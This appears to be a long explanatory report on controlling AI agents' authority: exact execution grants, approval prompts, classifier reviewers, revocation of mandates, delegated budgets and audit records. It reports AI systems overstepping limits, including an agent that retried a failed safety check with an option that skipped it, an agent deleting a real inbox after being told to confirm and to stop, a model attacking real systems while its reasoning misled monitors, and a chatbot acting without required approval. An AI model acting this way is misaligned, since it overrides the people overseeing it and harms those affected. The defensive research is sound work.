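A careful decision is worth little if the agent can change the action afterwards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, set out conditions for releasing authority for a single, fully specified action. Their example is a company transferring USDC, a digital currency:

1. An authorised request permits a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC to Alice, an approved recipient.
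2. The agent proposes a transfer of 7,500 to Alice, with the account, network and maximum fee filled in.
3. The policy engine checks the proposal against two policies. A root policy caps transfers at 10,000, and an operational policy lowers the cap to 9,000. The operational policy can add restrictions but can't remove any.
4. The engine also needs current evidence that Alice is on the approved list, that the account has enough money, and that enough people have approved this transfer.
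5. The system records the decision with hashes of the proposal and the evidence, both policy versions, and a start and end time.
6. A separate step issues a grant that works once, for that proposal only.
7. When the agent uses the grant, the system repeats the checks, uses up the grant and makes the transfer as one indivisible operation.

The human approval enters at step 4 as one piece of evidence. It doesn't give the agent any authority until the other conditions hold too. Later changes have these effects:

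| What changes after the decision | What happens to the grant |
|---|---|
| The recipient becomes Bob | It fails, because the proposal has a different hash |
| The amount becomes 7,600 | It fails, although 7,600 is under both caps |
| The company issues a new policy version | It fails, even if the new policy would allow the transfer |
| The approval record expires | It fails |
| The agent tries to use the grant again | It fails, because the first use consumed it |

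The same rule would apply to the invoices. If the manager approved a ledger entry of $480 and the agent changed it to $490, the approval would be stale even though both amounts are under $500. Under a new policy version, the engine has to decide again, but it could reuse the manager's approval without another prompt if the entry is the same and the new policy still accepts that approval.

Wu and colleagues tested a small prototype in which 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials. They don't present this as evidence that the system is ready for production. The method also depends on somebody listing every detail that matters. If the record included an attachment's name but not a hash of its contents, the agent could replace the contents after the manager approved the email.

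*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approval step in IBM's agent CUGA. The agent acts by writing code. Before the code runs, software outside the model scans it for calls to sensitive tools. If it finds one, it pauses the agent until a person confirms, unless an administrator has configured automatic approval. In a demonstration, a reworded request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the pause stops the code from running.

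Because the scan covers the code itself, the agent can't avoid the pause by describing its plan in harmless terms. But if the invoice agent writes a loop that posts one entry for each invoice on a list, a single confirmation could cover 40 entries, and their number and amounts would depend on what the list contains when the code runs. Under Wu and colleagues' conditions, each entry would need its own grant.

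### Fewer, broader approvals

Exact approvals require more prompts, which can make each decision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe. In its model, the safest guard doesn't ask about every action. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured over a session.

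Attackers could also try to wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Parkinson and colleagues add that narrow permissions lead people to approve broad ones just to make progress. Under their scheme, the agent would instead send its owner a single batched request when its budget runs out. Some evidence that people do give up on narrow permissions comes from Anthropic, which found that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

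The main argument against broad approvals is that they cover actions nobody has seen. If the manager allows all ledger entries under $500, the 40 wrong entries of $490 go through without a prompt. With a prompt for each entry, a manager who catches only 5% of bad entries would have an 87% chance of catching at least one if the decisions were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a manager who accepts the agent's misreading of the contract once is likely to accept it again. Separate prompts would still give the manager 40 chances to notice the pattern.

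Yan tested standing rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group answered a prompt for every action. A second answered only the prompts that a model passed on, which included all 7 excessive actions. The third group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

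The group with standing rules blocked 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that had to approve every action and 54% for the group with the model. After statistical adjustment, the standing-rules group was 20 percentage points below the group that approved every action. Its difference from the group with the model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time when the time spent setting up the rules was included.

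However, participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically. Because participants seldom decided in advance, Yan's result is weak evidence against doing so. It is better evidence that people who set their own rules may still approve too much.

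The categories also made it hard to decide in advance what to allow. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user wanted and a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for, so neither "allow" nor "never" would give the right result. The laboratory card avoids this problem because its limits describe one campaign. A broad approval is safest when its limits separate wanted actions from unwanted ones. An approver who can't state such limits is better off with separate prompts for the actions that are hardest to undo.

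### Software in place of the reviewer

Another way to reduce the load is to let a model answer the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic says that file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, and that a separate model, the classifier, judges most other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could argue for a bad action, or the tools' results, which could contain malicious text from a document. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reasons about it. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person.

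In early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without agreeing to overwrite its history, or might have approved a similar action earlier. An exact grant prevents this mistake of applying one approval to a different action.

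A later version of the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for that comparison. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in real traffic may differ.

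Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that an automated reviewer can help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when a model reviewed its actions. OpenAI had updated that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

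People may not know when software is answering approval requests for them. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes let an action through on its own even when the user had chosen "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft and explained that the user's request had implied permission. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. A classifier's decision is not an approval in the sense used here, because no authorised person made it.

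Software can also handle the clear cases and leave the rest to people. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests a monitor that traces which data went into each file. Two agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless runs when monitored. The monitor blocked actions it had too little information to judge, and only 76.7% of harmless runs finished when records were incomplete. The paper suggests sending these uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what information is missing.

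### When a model should stop and ask

A model can also decide to pause and ask a person a question. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. An invoice agent might therefore choose the wording of an email but ask whether the $500 limit applies to each entry or to the total.

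OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The new version treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people want, and relies on the model's judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Both versions therefore leave the model much of the decision about when to pause.

Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models is firmer in requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the ledger refused a correction of $510, the invoice agent would have to report that it couldn't finish instead of posting two entries of $255. Anthropic, by contrast, describes an agent that failed a safety check before releasing software, then tried again with an option that skipped the check.

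A model can also ignore an instruction to pause. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

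## Revoked mandates, resumed sessions and delegated work

A company can still stop an agent that ignores instructions if it can revoke the agent's authority to act, which means withdrawing a mandate or permission before its end date. Revocation works through the software around the model, so it works even if the model doesn't comply. But it depends on where the company stores the authority. If the authority is stored with the session, anything that keeps the session open may also keep the authority in force.

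### A session that outlives its approval

Suppose a company authorizes a coding agent to add passkey login, which lets users sign in without a password. The agent works for an hour, starts a sub-agent to repair failing tests, and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. A reviewer then finds a risky database change and freezes the code, and the company revokes the authorization.

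The revocation goes into the company's approval system. The software that runs the agent keeps a separate record containing the working files, unfinished steps and saved access tokens, which the revocation doesn't change. When the session resumes the next morning, the sub-agent finishes its repairs and the agent updates the pull request, although nobody has authorised either of them to continue.

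No component malfunctioned. Developers make sessions resumable so that users don't lose an hour's work when they close a laptop or something crashes. But an agent's authority has to be easy to end, whatever state the software is in. When people did this work at a keyboard, the session and the authority usually ended together, because people stopped working when they logged off. An agent can carry on overnight, after the person who wanted the work has changed their mind or left the company.

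McGuinness therefore keeps the authority in the Mission, which stays on the authorization server, outside the session. The draft treats a token's validity and the Mission's validity as separate facts, since a token can remain valid briefly after its Mission ends.

Keeping an agent's authority in a saved session is riskier than keeping it in a token. When a token expires, the agent's software has to ask the authorization server for a new one, and the server can refuse. A resumable session is designed to avoid that kind of interruption. A sub-agent started inside the session may also inherit its parent's files, tool connections and saved credentials without anyone deciding to give it that access.

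Michael and Roesner found that an old session in Claude Cowork, a commercial product, still had its permissions when the user reopened it. This is convenient if the user still wants the work done, but reopening a session is weak evidence that they do.

### Sessions that carry authority

The opposing design gives authority to the session itself but keeps the session's security record away from the agent. *Bounded Agents*, for example, keeps a signed record in its gateway.

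In Parkinson and colleagues' design, a trusted issuer opens each session when an owner starts a task, so an agent can't clear its history by requesting a new session. With their example settings, a lease on extra authority lasts at most 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing and just under 7 for administering.

These leases answer part of the objection, because the extra authority expires even if the session continues. But the scheme doesn't check whether the owner still wants the task done. If the company revoked the passkey approval in the evening, an agent resumed the next morning could still request a new lease to write code. The issuer would check the owner's limits, the budget and the forbidden combinations, and might well grant the lease.

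A mandate alone doesn't record what the agent has read. Suppose the software restored the coding agent's context but gave it an empty security history. The context might contain passwords from a private file, yet the policy engine would treat the agent as if it had read nothing sensitive. Parkinson and colleagues avoid this by ending a session only when the agent's context is gone.

Much of the dispute arises because "session" has two meanings. McGuinness's objection applies to saved working state that the agent's own software controls. The opposing design relies on a security record that the agent's software can't alter. A company can keep both, as long as it doesn't treat either as a substitute for the mandate.

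### Checking the mandate on resumption

The two designs fit together if a trusted issuer opens the session and the session's record includes the mandate's identifier. The coding session would then resume like this:

1. The agent's software loads the saved files, context and unfinished steps.
2. It sends the mandate's identifier to the server that holds the mandate, which returns the mandate's current state.
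3. If the mandate is active, the issuer restores the session's budgets and its history of what the agent has read. The agent can then request new tokens.
4. If the mandate is not active, the software cancels the queued steps and stops the sub-agents. The files stay available for inspection, but no agent can act on them.

This combines parts of several proposals and is not a tested product. It also leaves a gap, because a session that runs for ten hours without a break never resumes. McGuinness requires the authorization server to check the Mission whenever it issues or renews a token, including a token for a sub-agent. With five-minute tokens, the server would check about every five minutes even if the agent never paused. A company could add another check before any action that is hard to undo.

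If the server is unreachable when a session resumes, the company has to choose between pausing work that may be authorised and continuing work that may not be. It could let the agent keep reading files for a few minutes based on the server's last reply, but hold back ledger entries and emails. An unnecessary pause is annoying, but people notice it and can fix the cause, whereas work that continues after a revocation may look normal in the logs.

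The check is also reliable only if the record is kept up to date. If the legal department suspends a freight vendor but nobody revokes the invoice mandate, the server will still return "active". The same is true if the finance manager leaves the company and the departure process doesn't cover mandates.

### What revocation can stop

A Mission becomes active when it is approved. It is revoked when the approver, the person the task is for, or an administrator withdraws it, and a company's policy can also end it. It expires when its end date passes. Revocation and expiry are final, so a company that changes its mind needs a new Mission and a new approval. An optional companion draft adds a suspended state for pauses. Software that receives a state it doesn't recognise must treat the Mission as inactive.

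The authorization server must check the Mission's state and issue the token as one indivisible operation, so that a revocation can't happen between the two steps. McGuinness also requires a way to revoke a Mission by its identifier alone, because a manager might otherwise need one of the agent's tokens to stop the agent.

Tokens already issued remain valid until they expire. With the draft's 300-second example token, an agent that renewed its token just before the revocation could post ledger entries for almost five more minutes. A service can close most of this gap by checking each token it receives with the authorization server, which reports even an unexpired token as inactive once its Mission has ended. But this feature is optional, and it adds an exchange to every request.

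Hardt's AAuth has a similar limitation. A commentary on the protocol, *aauth now has a mission layer*, concludes that revoking a mission doesn't guarantee that a running agent will stop, because stopping depends on things like token lifetimes.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a broader tool that would let a security team's software ask an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. This makes sense when an account has been stolen. But it's too blunt for stopping one unwanted task, because revoking all of the finance manager's tokens could also interrupt the manager's other work.

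Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of a revocation depends on how far each action has progressed. For the invoice session, the possibilities look like this:

| At the time of revocation | What revocation can prevent | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has read a contract | Further reading | The copy in its context, notes or drafts |
| An email is waiting to go out | Sending it, if the software checks the mandate again first | Nothing has left the company yet |
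| The agent has submitted a ledger entry and has no reply | Another attempt | The accounting system may still post the entry |
| The vendor has received the email | Further emails | The vendor has the information |

Stopping an agent partway can also leave unfinished work that someone has to complete or undo. If the manager revokes the mandate after the $480 entry, the agent never posts the $310 correction or tells the vendor. Reversing the $480 entry would be a compensating action, which Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, treat as a new action that needs its own authority. Under that rule, the agent couldn't use the revoked mandate to reverse the entry.

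Shared sub-agents also complicate revocation. Suppose the sub-agent that checks freight charges also works for a budgeting agent under a different mandate. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that can revoke one link in a network of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid chain of authority leads to it. This protects the budgeting work, but the sub-agent could also use that access to keep working on the invoices, unless each request identifies the mandate it serves.

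### Two sub-agents and one purchase

Delegation can break a limit even when every agent obeys its own instructions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing sub-agents and allows each to buy one. Both do so, and the user ends up with two.

Narrowing the scope of each sub-agent's permissions doesn't prevent two sub-agents from together spending more than their parent was allowed, even though neither has more authority than the parent. Zhu and Wang explain that a permission describes which actions an agent may take, and software can copy it to two agents without making it any broader. A spending limit has to shrink as it is used, so copying it would let each agent spend the full amount.

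The Mission draft restricts delegation but doesn't solve this problem. In its invoice example, an agent can delegate the permission to read invoices through at most two levels of sub-agents. This limits the length of the chain but doesn't limit the number of sub-agents at each level. If that number matters, McGuinness recommends restricting who may receive authority. The agent can't delegate the permission to write ledger entries, so the problem doesn't arise for that permission.

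Zhou and Zhang propose having the system reserve part of the shared limit before each purchase:

1. Sub-agent A requests a purchase.
2. In one indivisible step, the system checks that one purchase remains and reserves it for A.
3. Sub-agent B requests a purchase. None remains, so the system refuses.
4. A buys the item, and the system marks the reservation as used.

If the check and the reservation were separate steps, both sub-agents could pass the check, like the two agents in Peng and Wu's example.

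Retries can also turn one authorised purchase into two. If the store completes A's order but its reply is lost, A may order again. A common precaution is to give the purchase an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the store can recognise the repeat and return the original result.

This works well for ordinary programs, which usually repeat the same request. A model that hits a timeout may make a new plan, such as switching to another store, changing the order or splitting it in two. The new request would then have a different identifier. An identifier only prevents a service from carrying out the same request twice, so the shared reservation has to cover every way the agent could buy the item.

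### When the outcome is unknown

A system that uses reservations must decide when to release them. Zhu and Wang show how releasing one after a timeout can break a limit of two payments. In their example, sub-agents A and B start with one payment each.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the parent agent.
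4. B receives that allowance and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

Three payments have now gone out under a limit of two. A longer timeout wouldn't remove the problem, because when no confirmation has arrived, the controlling software can't tell whether the payment never happened or its confirmation is late.

Their solution is to keep the allowance out of use until there is evidence of what happened. At every moment, the system's accounts must satisfy this equation:

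available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money in transit is moving from one agent's allowance to another's. Reserved money is set aside for a request the system hasn't yet released for sending. Quarantined money belongs to a request that may have gone out, and committed money has a confirmed use. The system forfeits money when nobody can establish the outcome, so no agent can spend it again.

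Suppose the invoice agent has a total limit of $2,000. The accounting system has confirmed the $310 entry but hasn't replied about the $480 one.

| What happens next | Available | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | $1,210 | $480 | $310 | $0 |
| A confirmation arrives | $1,210 | $0 | $790 | $0 |
| The accounting system proves the entry didn't and can't go through | $1,690 | $0 | $310 | $0 |
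| The company gives up trying to find out | $1,210 | $0 | $310 | $480 |

In the third row, the proof has to show that the old request has not gone through and never will. The accounting system must therefore guarantee that it will reject the request if it arrives late. Zhu and Wang do this with a generation number that increases when the system reissues an allowance. The number also protects against resumed sessions. If a company gives yesterday's unspent allowance to a new agent and the old session then resumes, the service rejects new requests with the old number. A request it accepted before the change can still go through.

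The software must also save a record that the money is quarantined before it sends the payment request. A crash between these steps can tie up money for a request that never went out, but it can't leave a payment with no money set aside for it.

When the outcome of a request is unknown, revoking the mandate blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the original request succeeded. Zhou and Zhang note that services differ in whether they can cancel a request, detect duplicates or report whether a request went through. A service that detects duplicates but doesn't report outcomes can make an authorised retry safe and still leave the company unsure how much of the limit remains.

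Zhu and Wang also prove that two agents that can't communicate can't both be free to spend the same unit. Suppose each agent must be able to spend it without waiting for the other. Each then has to approve a request when it alone receives one. If both receive requests while disconnected, neither can tell that the other has one too, so both approve and the same unit is spent twice.

The company must therefore divide the $2,000 limit in advance or make agents wait until they can check with each other. But if it split the limit equally among five sub-agents, each would have $400 and none could post the $480 correction.

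Zhu and Wang tested the design in ten failure scenarios, with nine forced shutdowns in total. None broke the limit, and their checker caught a deliberately faulty version that released money after a timeout. The tests ran on one machine with a simulated service and didn't cover moving allowances between separate databases, so they are better evidence for the accounting rules than for how ordinary commercial services would behave. The guarantee also requires every payment to pass through a gateway that keeps a searchable record of outcomes. A misbehaving sub-agent could still tie up its own allowance by starting requests that never finish.

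Zhu and Wang cite earlier research that documents 63 budget overruns in production systems, though the count doesn't measure how often agents overspend.

### One task in several sessions

The same problems appear when a task runs over several sessions and its spending limit restarts with each one. With a limit of $2,000 per session, a manager who runs July, August and September as separate sessions has in effect allowed $6,000, perhaps without meaning to. The limit should apply to the whole mandate, with every session reserving money from the same account.

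If only a trusted issuer can open sessions, an agent can't reset its own limits by opening a new one. But the limits still reset if the manager starts the same task three times and the issuer treats each one as new.

*MAGIQ* (2026) describes a system that counts sessions between agents and stores the count outside any one session. When one agent wants to open a session with another, a provider checks that both agents' policies allow the contact. The provider also keeps a counter for the pair. The counter starts at the smaller of the two agents' budgets and falls by one with each new session. Ending a session and opening another doesn't restore it.

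The formal definition seems to contain a mistake. It allows a session if the counter is no higher than the starting budget, which is always true because the counter only falls. An implementation would need to check that the counter is above zero. The counter also tracks only how many sessions the pair opens, so a single session could still contain 40 wrong ledger entries.

Forbidden combinations of actions can also span sessions, as in the attack variant that *Bounded Agents* missed. A shared spending total wouldn't catch an agent that reads data in one session and sends it in another. The system would need to detect that the second session had access to something from the first.

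Memory often connects one session to another. Suppose the invoice agent reads several freight contracts and saves a note that one carrier charges 8% less than another. A week later, the agent loads the note in a new session and writes to a vendor. It has opened no contracts in that session, so a policy engine with an empty history would treat the note as harmless. Parkinson and colleagues assume that an agent's context, memory and caches disappear when a session ends, so their guarantees don't cover an agent that keeps notes between sessions.

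An agent's memory can also distort an approval. The manager may have agreed to one email to one vendor, but the agent's note might read "manager approved emailing vendors". Zhou and Zhang argue that an approval should keep its limits when an agent summarises it. They suggest linking each statement in a summary to its original evidence and recording which decisions that evidence may influence. The policy engine could then check the original approval instead of the note.

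### Keeping a history and its privacy cost

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system called GAAP that tracks private data from one task to the next. It has three stores:

- a database of the user's private data, such as a date of birth or an email password
- a database of permissions, each allowing or forbidding one item to go to one outside party
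- a log of which items have already gone to whom

In the GAAP paper's example, a user asks an agent to check in for a flight, and the agent gives the airline the user's passport number. In a later task, the user asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation might contain the passport number, but a system with no record of the first task would have no basis for flagging it. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in its log and treats the confirmation as possibly containing the number. If the user hasn't already decided whether the friend may receive the number, GAAP pauses and asks.

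GAAP blocked all the data disclosure attacks that Stanley and colleagues tested, but it reduced the task completion rate by up to 10%. This is good evidence that keeping a history across tasks can prevent leaks without making an agent useless. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so it wouldn't stop an agent from posting a wrong ledger entry. It also doesn't protect private data that the user types into a prompt.

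If GAAP has no description of what a service returns, it has to assume that any reply could include everything the user ever gave that service. A good description can rule out some of this. For example, a flight-status service might return a passenger's name but never a password. Somebody has to write and check these descriptions, and the user has to answer more questions when one is missing.

GAAP protects the user by keeping a detailed record of their life in one place. If a user allows an airline to receive their passport number "just once", GAAP doesn't save the permission, but it does log the disclosure, because the airline still has the number. GAAP can run on the user's own machine, so the record needn't go to the model provider. An employer that ran a similar system centrally could end up with such a record for every employee.

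Records of authority can reveal a lot even when they contain no private documents. The Mission's identifier is the same at every service the agent uses, so services that compare their logs can link the agent's activities. McGuinness chose a shared identifier so that auditors could connect actions to one approved task, and leaves a less linkable version for later work. In *MAGIQ*, the provider learns which agents contact each other and how often.

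Zhu and Wang recommend using opaque identifiers, encrypting detailed receipts and setting rules for deletion. Some records are easier to delete than others. Once the mandate has ended and every request has a known outcome, a company no longer needs the invoice agent's running total to enforce the limit. But if GAAP deleted the entry about the passport number, it could no longer recognise that the airline's next confirmation might contain that number.

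## Session records and what investigators can reconstruct

A running total is enough to enforce a spending limit, but an auditor who wants to know why an agent took an action needs a much more detailed record. Suppose a freight company complains in December that the invoice agent's email revealed its confidential rate to a competitor. The session ended in October, and the finance manager remembers only clicking "approve" on something. The auditor's findings will depend on what the software at the manager's company recorded during the session.

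### What one entry has to contain

*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) argues that a company needs evidence of who owns an agent, which permissions were in force when it acted, why the policy layer allowed the action, and what the agent had read beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents.

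These requirements and the mandates and approvals described earlier make up about eight fields. The table shows them for the email at step 7 of the invoice session, with invented times and version numbers.

| Field | Entry for the email | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | The mandate's identifier, the session number and step 7 | Matching entries in the mail server and the accounting system |
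| Mandate | Third-quarter reconciliation, first version, approved by the finance manager, ends December 31, 2026 | Whether writing to a vendor was part of the task |
| Acting agent | The main invoice agent, using its own account | That the manager did not send the email personally |
| Proposed action | Send an email to the vendor's contact on file, with the full text | Whether the text contained the other company's rate |
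| Data that prompted it | Two invoices, the payment records and the sub-agent's report, which drew on several freight contracts | How the rate could have reached the email |
| Rule results | Score of 0.648 against a threshold of 0.5, so approval required; policy version 12 | Whether the engine applied the right rules |
| Approval | The finance manager, October 5, 10:41, with a hash of the text on the screen | Whether the screen showed the sentence with the rate |
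| Actual effect | The mail server accepted the message at 10:42 | Whether the email left the company |

The main agent received only the sub-agent's final report, so without a separate entry for step 4, the auditor couldn't tell which contracts the sub-agent had opened.

The software has to write each entry in two parts, recording the action before it happens and its effect afterward. If the second part is missing, the auditor should treat the outcome as unknown and, if the action was sending an email, check the mail server.

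Goli also wants the record to show whether an input influenced a decision, which is harder. A log can show that the agent read a contract before it wrote the email, but not that the contract changed what it wrote. An investigator could test this by rerunning the model from the step where it wrote the email, without the contract, and comparing the two emails. That requires the agent's full context at that step and access to the same version of the model.

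### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that if the auditor asked the agent why it included the rate, the answer would be confident but worth very little in a dispute, where the other side wants to see who authorised the action and within what limits.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation, which is how the models described them in their written reasoning. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

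Several experiments changed Anthropic's view of the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, one of its most powerful models. Researchers reran the model from different points in the session, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model was then more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers asked follow-up questions, the model admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

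Software that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled in the same way. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the old sessions, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour.

An agent's explanations are still worth keeping. During one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, which is useful evidence about that session. But such text should be labeled in the record as the agent's statement and stored beside the tool calls and the replies from other software. Investigators can establish what the agent sent in the disputed email from the mail server's copy, whatever the agent wrote in its closing summary.

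The software that enforces a limit is a good source for the record because it handles every request, including any the model describes inaccurately. Neely describes a demonstration by ServiceNow, a business software company, in which an agent could process refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and software outside the model stopped a $40 one.

### Refusing an action when the record can't be written

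An independent record doesn't help if the relevant entry is missing. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a rule meant to prevent this. The policy engine must save its decision before it answers the agent, and if it can't save the decision, it returns none. *Bounded Agents* has a similar check, but Shaw adds a measurement of whether the records stay complete when parts of the system fail.

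In Shaw's example, an agent asks to refund $450, the engine allows it, and the agent issues the refund. The database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The refund now has no record, and nothing in the remaining records reveals the gap, even if the company uses a tamper-evident log. The usual design for such a log is a hash chain:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of an entry in a standard form, hᵢ is its hash, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ denotes concatenation. If someone alters an old entry, its hash and all the later ones stop matching. But if the newest entries disappear, every link in the shorter chain is still correct.

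Oathpost, the system Shaw built and tested, works like this:

1. The agent's software asks for a decision on a tool call and gives the call a unique identifier.
2. The engine checks its rules, the agent's permissions and any approvals.
3. It adds the decision to the hash chain and waits until the database has written it to disk.
4. Only then does it answer.
5. If any of these steps fails, it returns an error instead of a decision.

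A setting determines what the agent's software does after an error. If it "fails closed", it refuses the tool call. If it "fails open", it lets the call run and saves a gap marker, a note that the call ran without a decision. Oathpost fails open by default, so a company gets the stricter guarantee only if it changes the setting.

Shaw ran the system five times under each of 13 kinds of fault, and five times without any fault for comparison. The faults included crashing the database, cutting the network, filling the storage and killing the engine. A separate program compared the answers clients received with the entries in the chain. Across 155,946 requests, it found no missing decisions, no duplicates and no entries without a request.

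Shaw also checked that this program could detect a loss. In five further runs, the database confirmed entries before writing them to disk, and Shaw crashed it. The database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five hash chains still passed verification, so a valid chain does not prove that a record is complete.

Another test covered 17,810 tool calls on the agent's side, some made while the database, the engine or a counter store was down. When the software was set to enforce the rules and fail closed, no call ran without a recorded permission.

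The errors that did occur were in the opposite direction. In the main test, the engine recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client. Another 4,548, or 3.6% of the decisions clients received, arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Oathpost's client software would have timed out. If the engine recorded its permission for the $480 ledger entry but the answer came too late, the agent would not post the entry, and an auditor who added up the permitted entries would count $480 that never reached the books. Shaw therefore advises auditors to read the chain as a list of decisions and to look elsewhere for evidence that an action ran.

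### What the rule costs

The delay is small for a single agent. At 20 decisions per second, the median answer took 28 milliseconds, and writing the entry took up about 45% of the engine's time. A model call often takes seconds, so the finance manager wouldn't notice the delay.

Capacity is a bigger concern, because each customer organisation has one chain that accepts one entry at a time. Shaw measured the highest rate at which 99% of answers arrived within half a second. Over five repetitions, the median was 58.5 decisions per second, with a range from 19.4 to 63.9. A company with a thousand agents, each acting once every ten seconds, would need 100 decisions per second. Shaw suggests such a company could split its records over several chains, though they would be harder to check.

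Not waiting for the disk would hardly help, since the median rose only to 59.6. The distance to the database matters much more. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, the engine delivered about one decision per second while clients requested 30.

The rule also makes agents depend on the logging system. The table shows what happened to requests from software that failed closed during 20-second faults.

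| What failed | Requests sent during the fault that got a decision |
|---|---|
| The database crashed | 132 of 1,380 |
| The database slowed down by 50 milliseconds each way | 173 of 1,415 |
| The storage for records filled up | 486 of 1,362 |
| The component that evaluates rules crashed | 21 of 1,380 |
| The store of counters crashed | 79 of 1,382 |

Service typically returned about a second after Shaw repaired the fault. In a real company, the repair could take much longer, and a full disk on the last day of a quarter would stop every agent until somebody freed up space.

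A company could reduce this disruption by failing closed only for consequential actions. Shaw cites Tracekit, a system that sets the behaviour separately for each class of tool. The invoice agent might then keep reading during an outage but be unable to post entries or send mail. If it opened a confidential contract during the outage, a rule about leaks would still depend on that read when the agent later tried to send its email, so the policy engine would have to load the gap markers into the session state.

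Failing open can also disable limits that rely on counters. If Oathpost's counter store is down, the engine still answers software without the strict settings, treating the counters as zero. The record lists the affected rules as "not evaluated", so an auditor can find the affected decisions afterwards.

Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it, and ran everything on one laptop. Speeds would differ on other machines, and the tests didn't include a power failure. Shaw also assumed that the administrator was honest. A dishonest one could delete the newest entries before the system sealed them with a signed checkpoint, and up to several hundred entries at a time were unsealed. Shaw also assumes that every action goes through the engine, so an agent that finds another route leaves no entry.

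### What current protocols record

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Its July 2026 release lets a company manage agents' access centrally, through the same identity service it uses for employees. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), Duraphe calls this a real improvement but criticises the protocol for having no built-in standards for tracing and logging. With central access control, the company could show that the invoice agent had permission to use the accounting system in October. To find out what the agent did there, the company would have to rely on whatever each connected system had logged.

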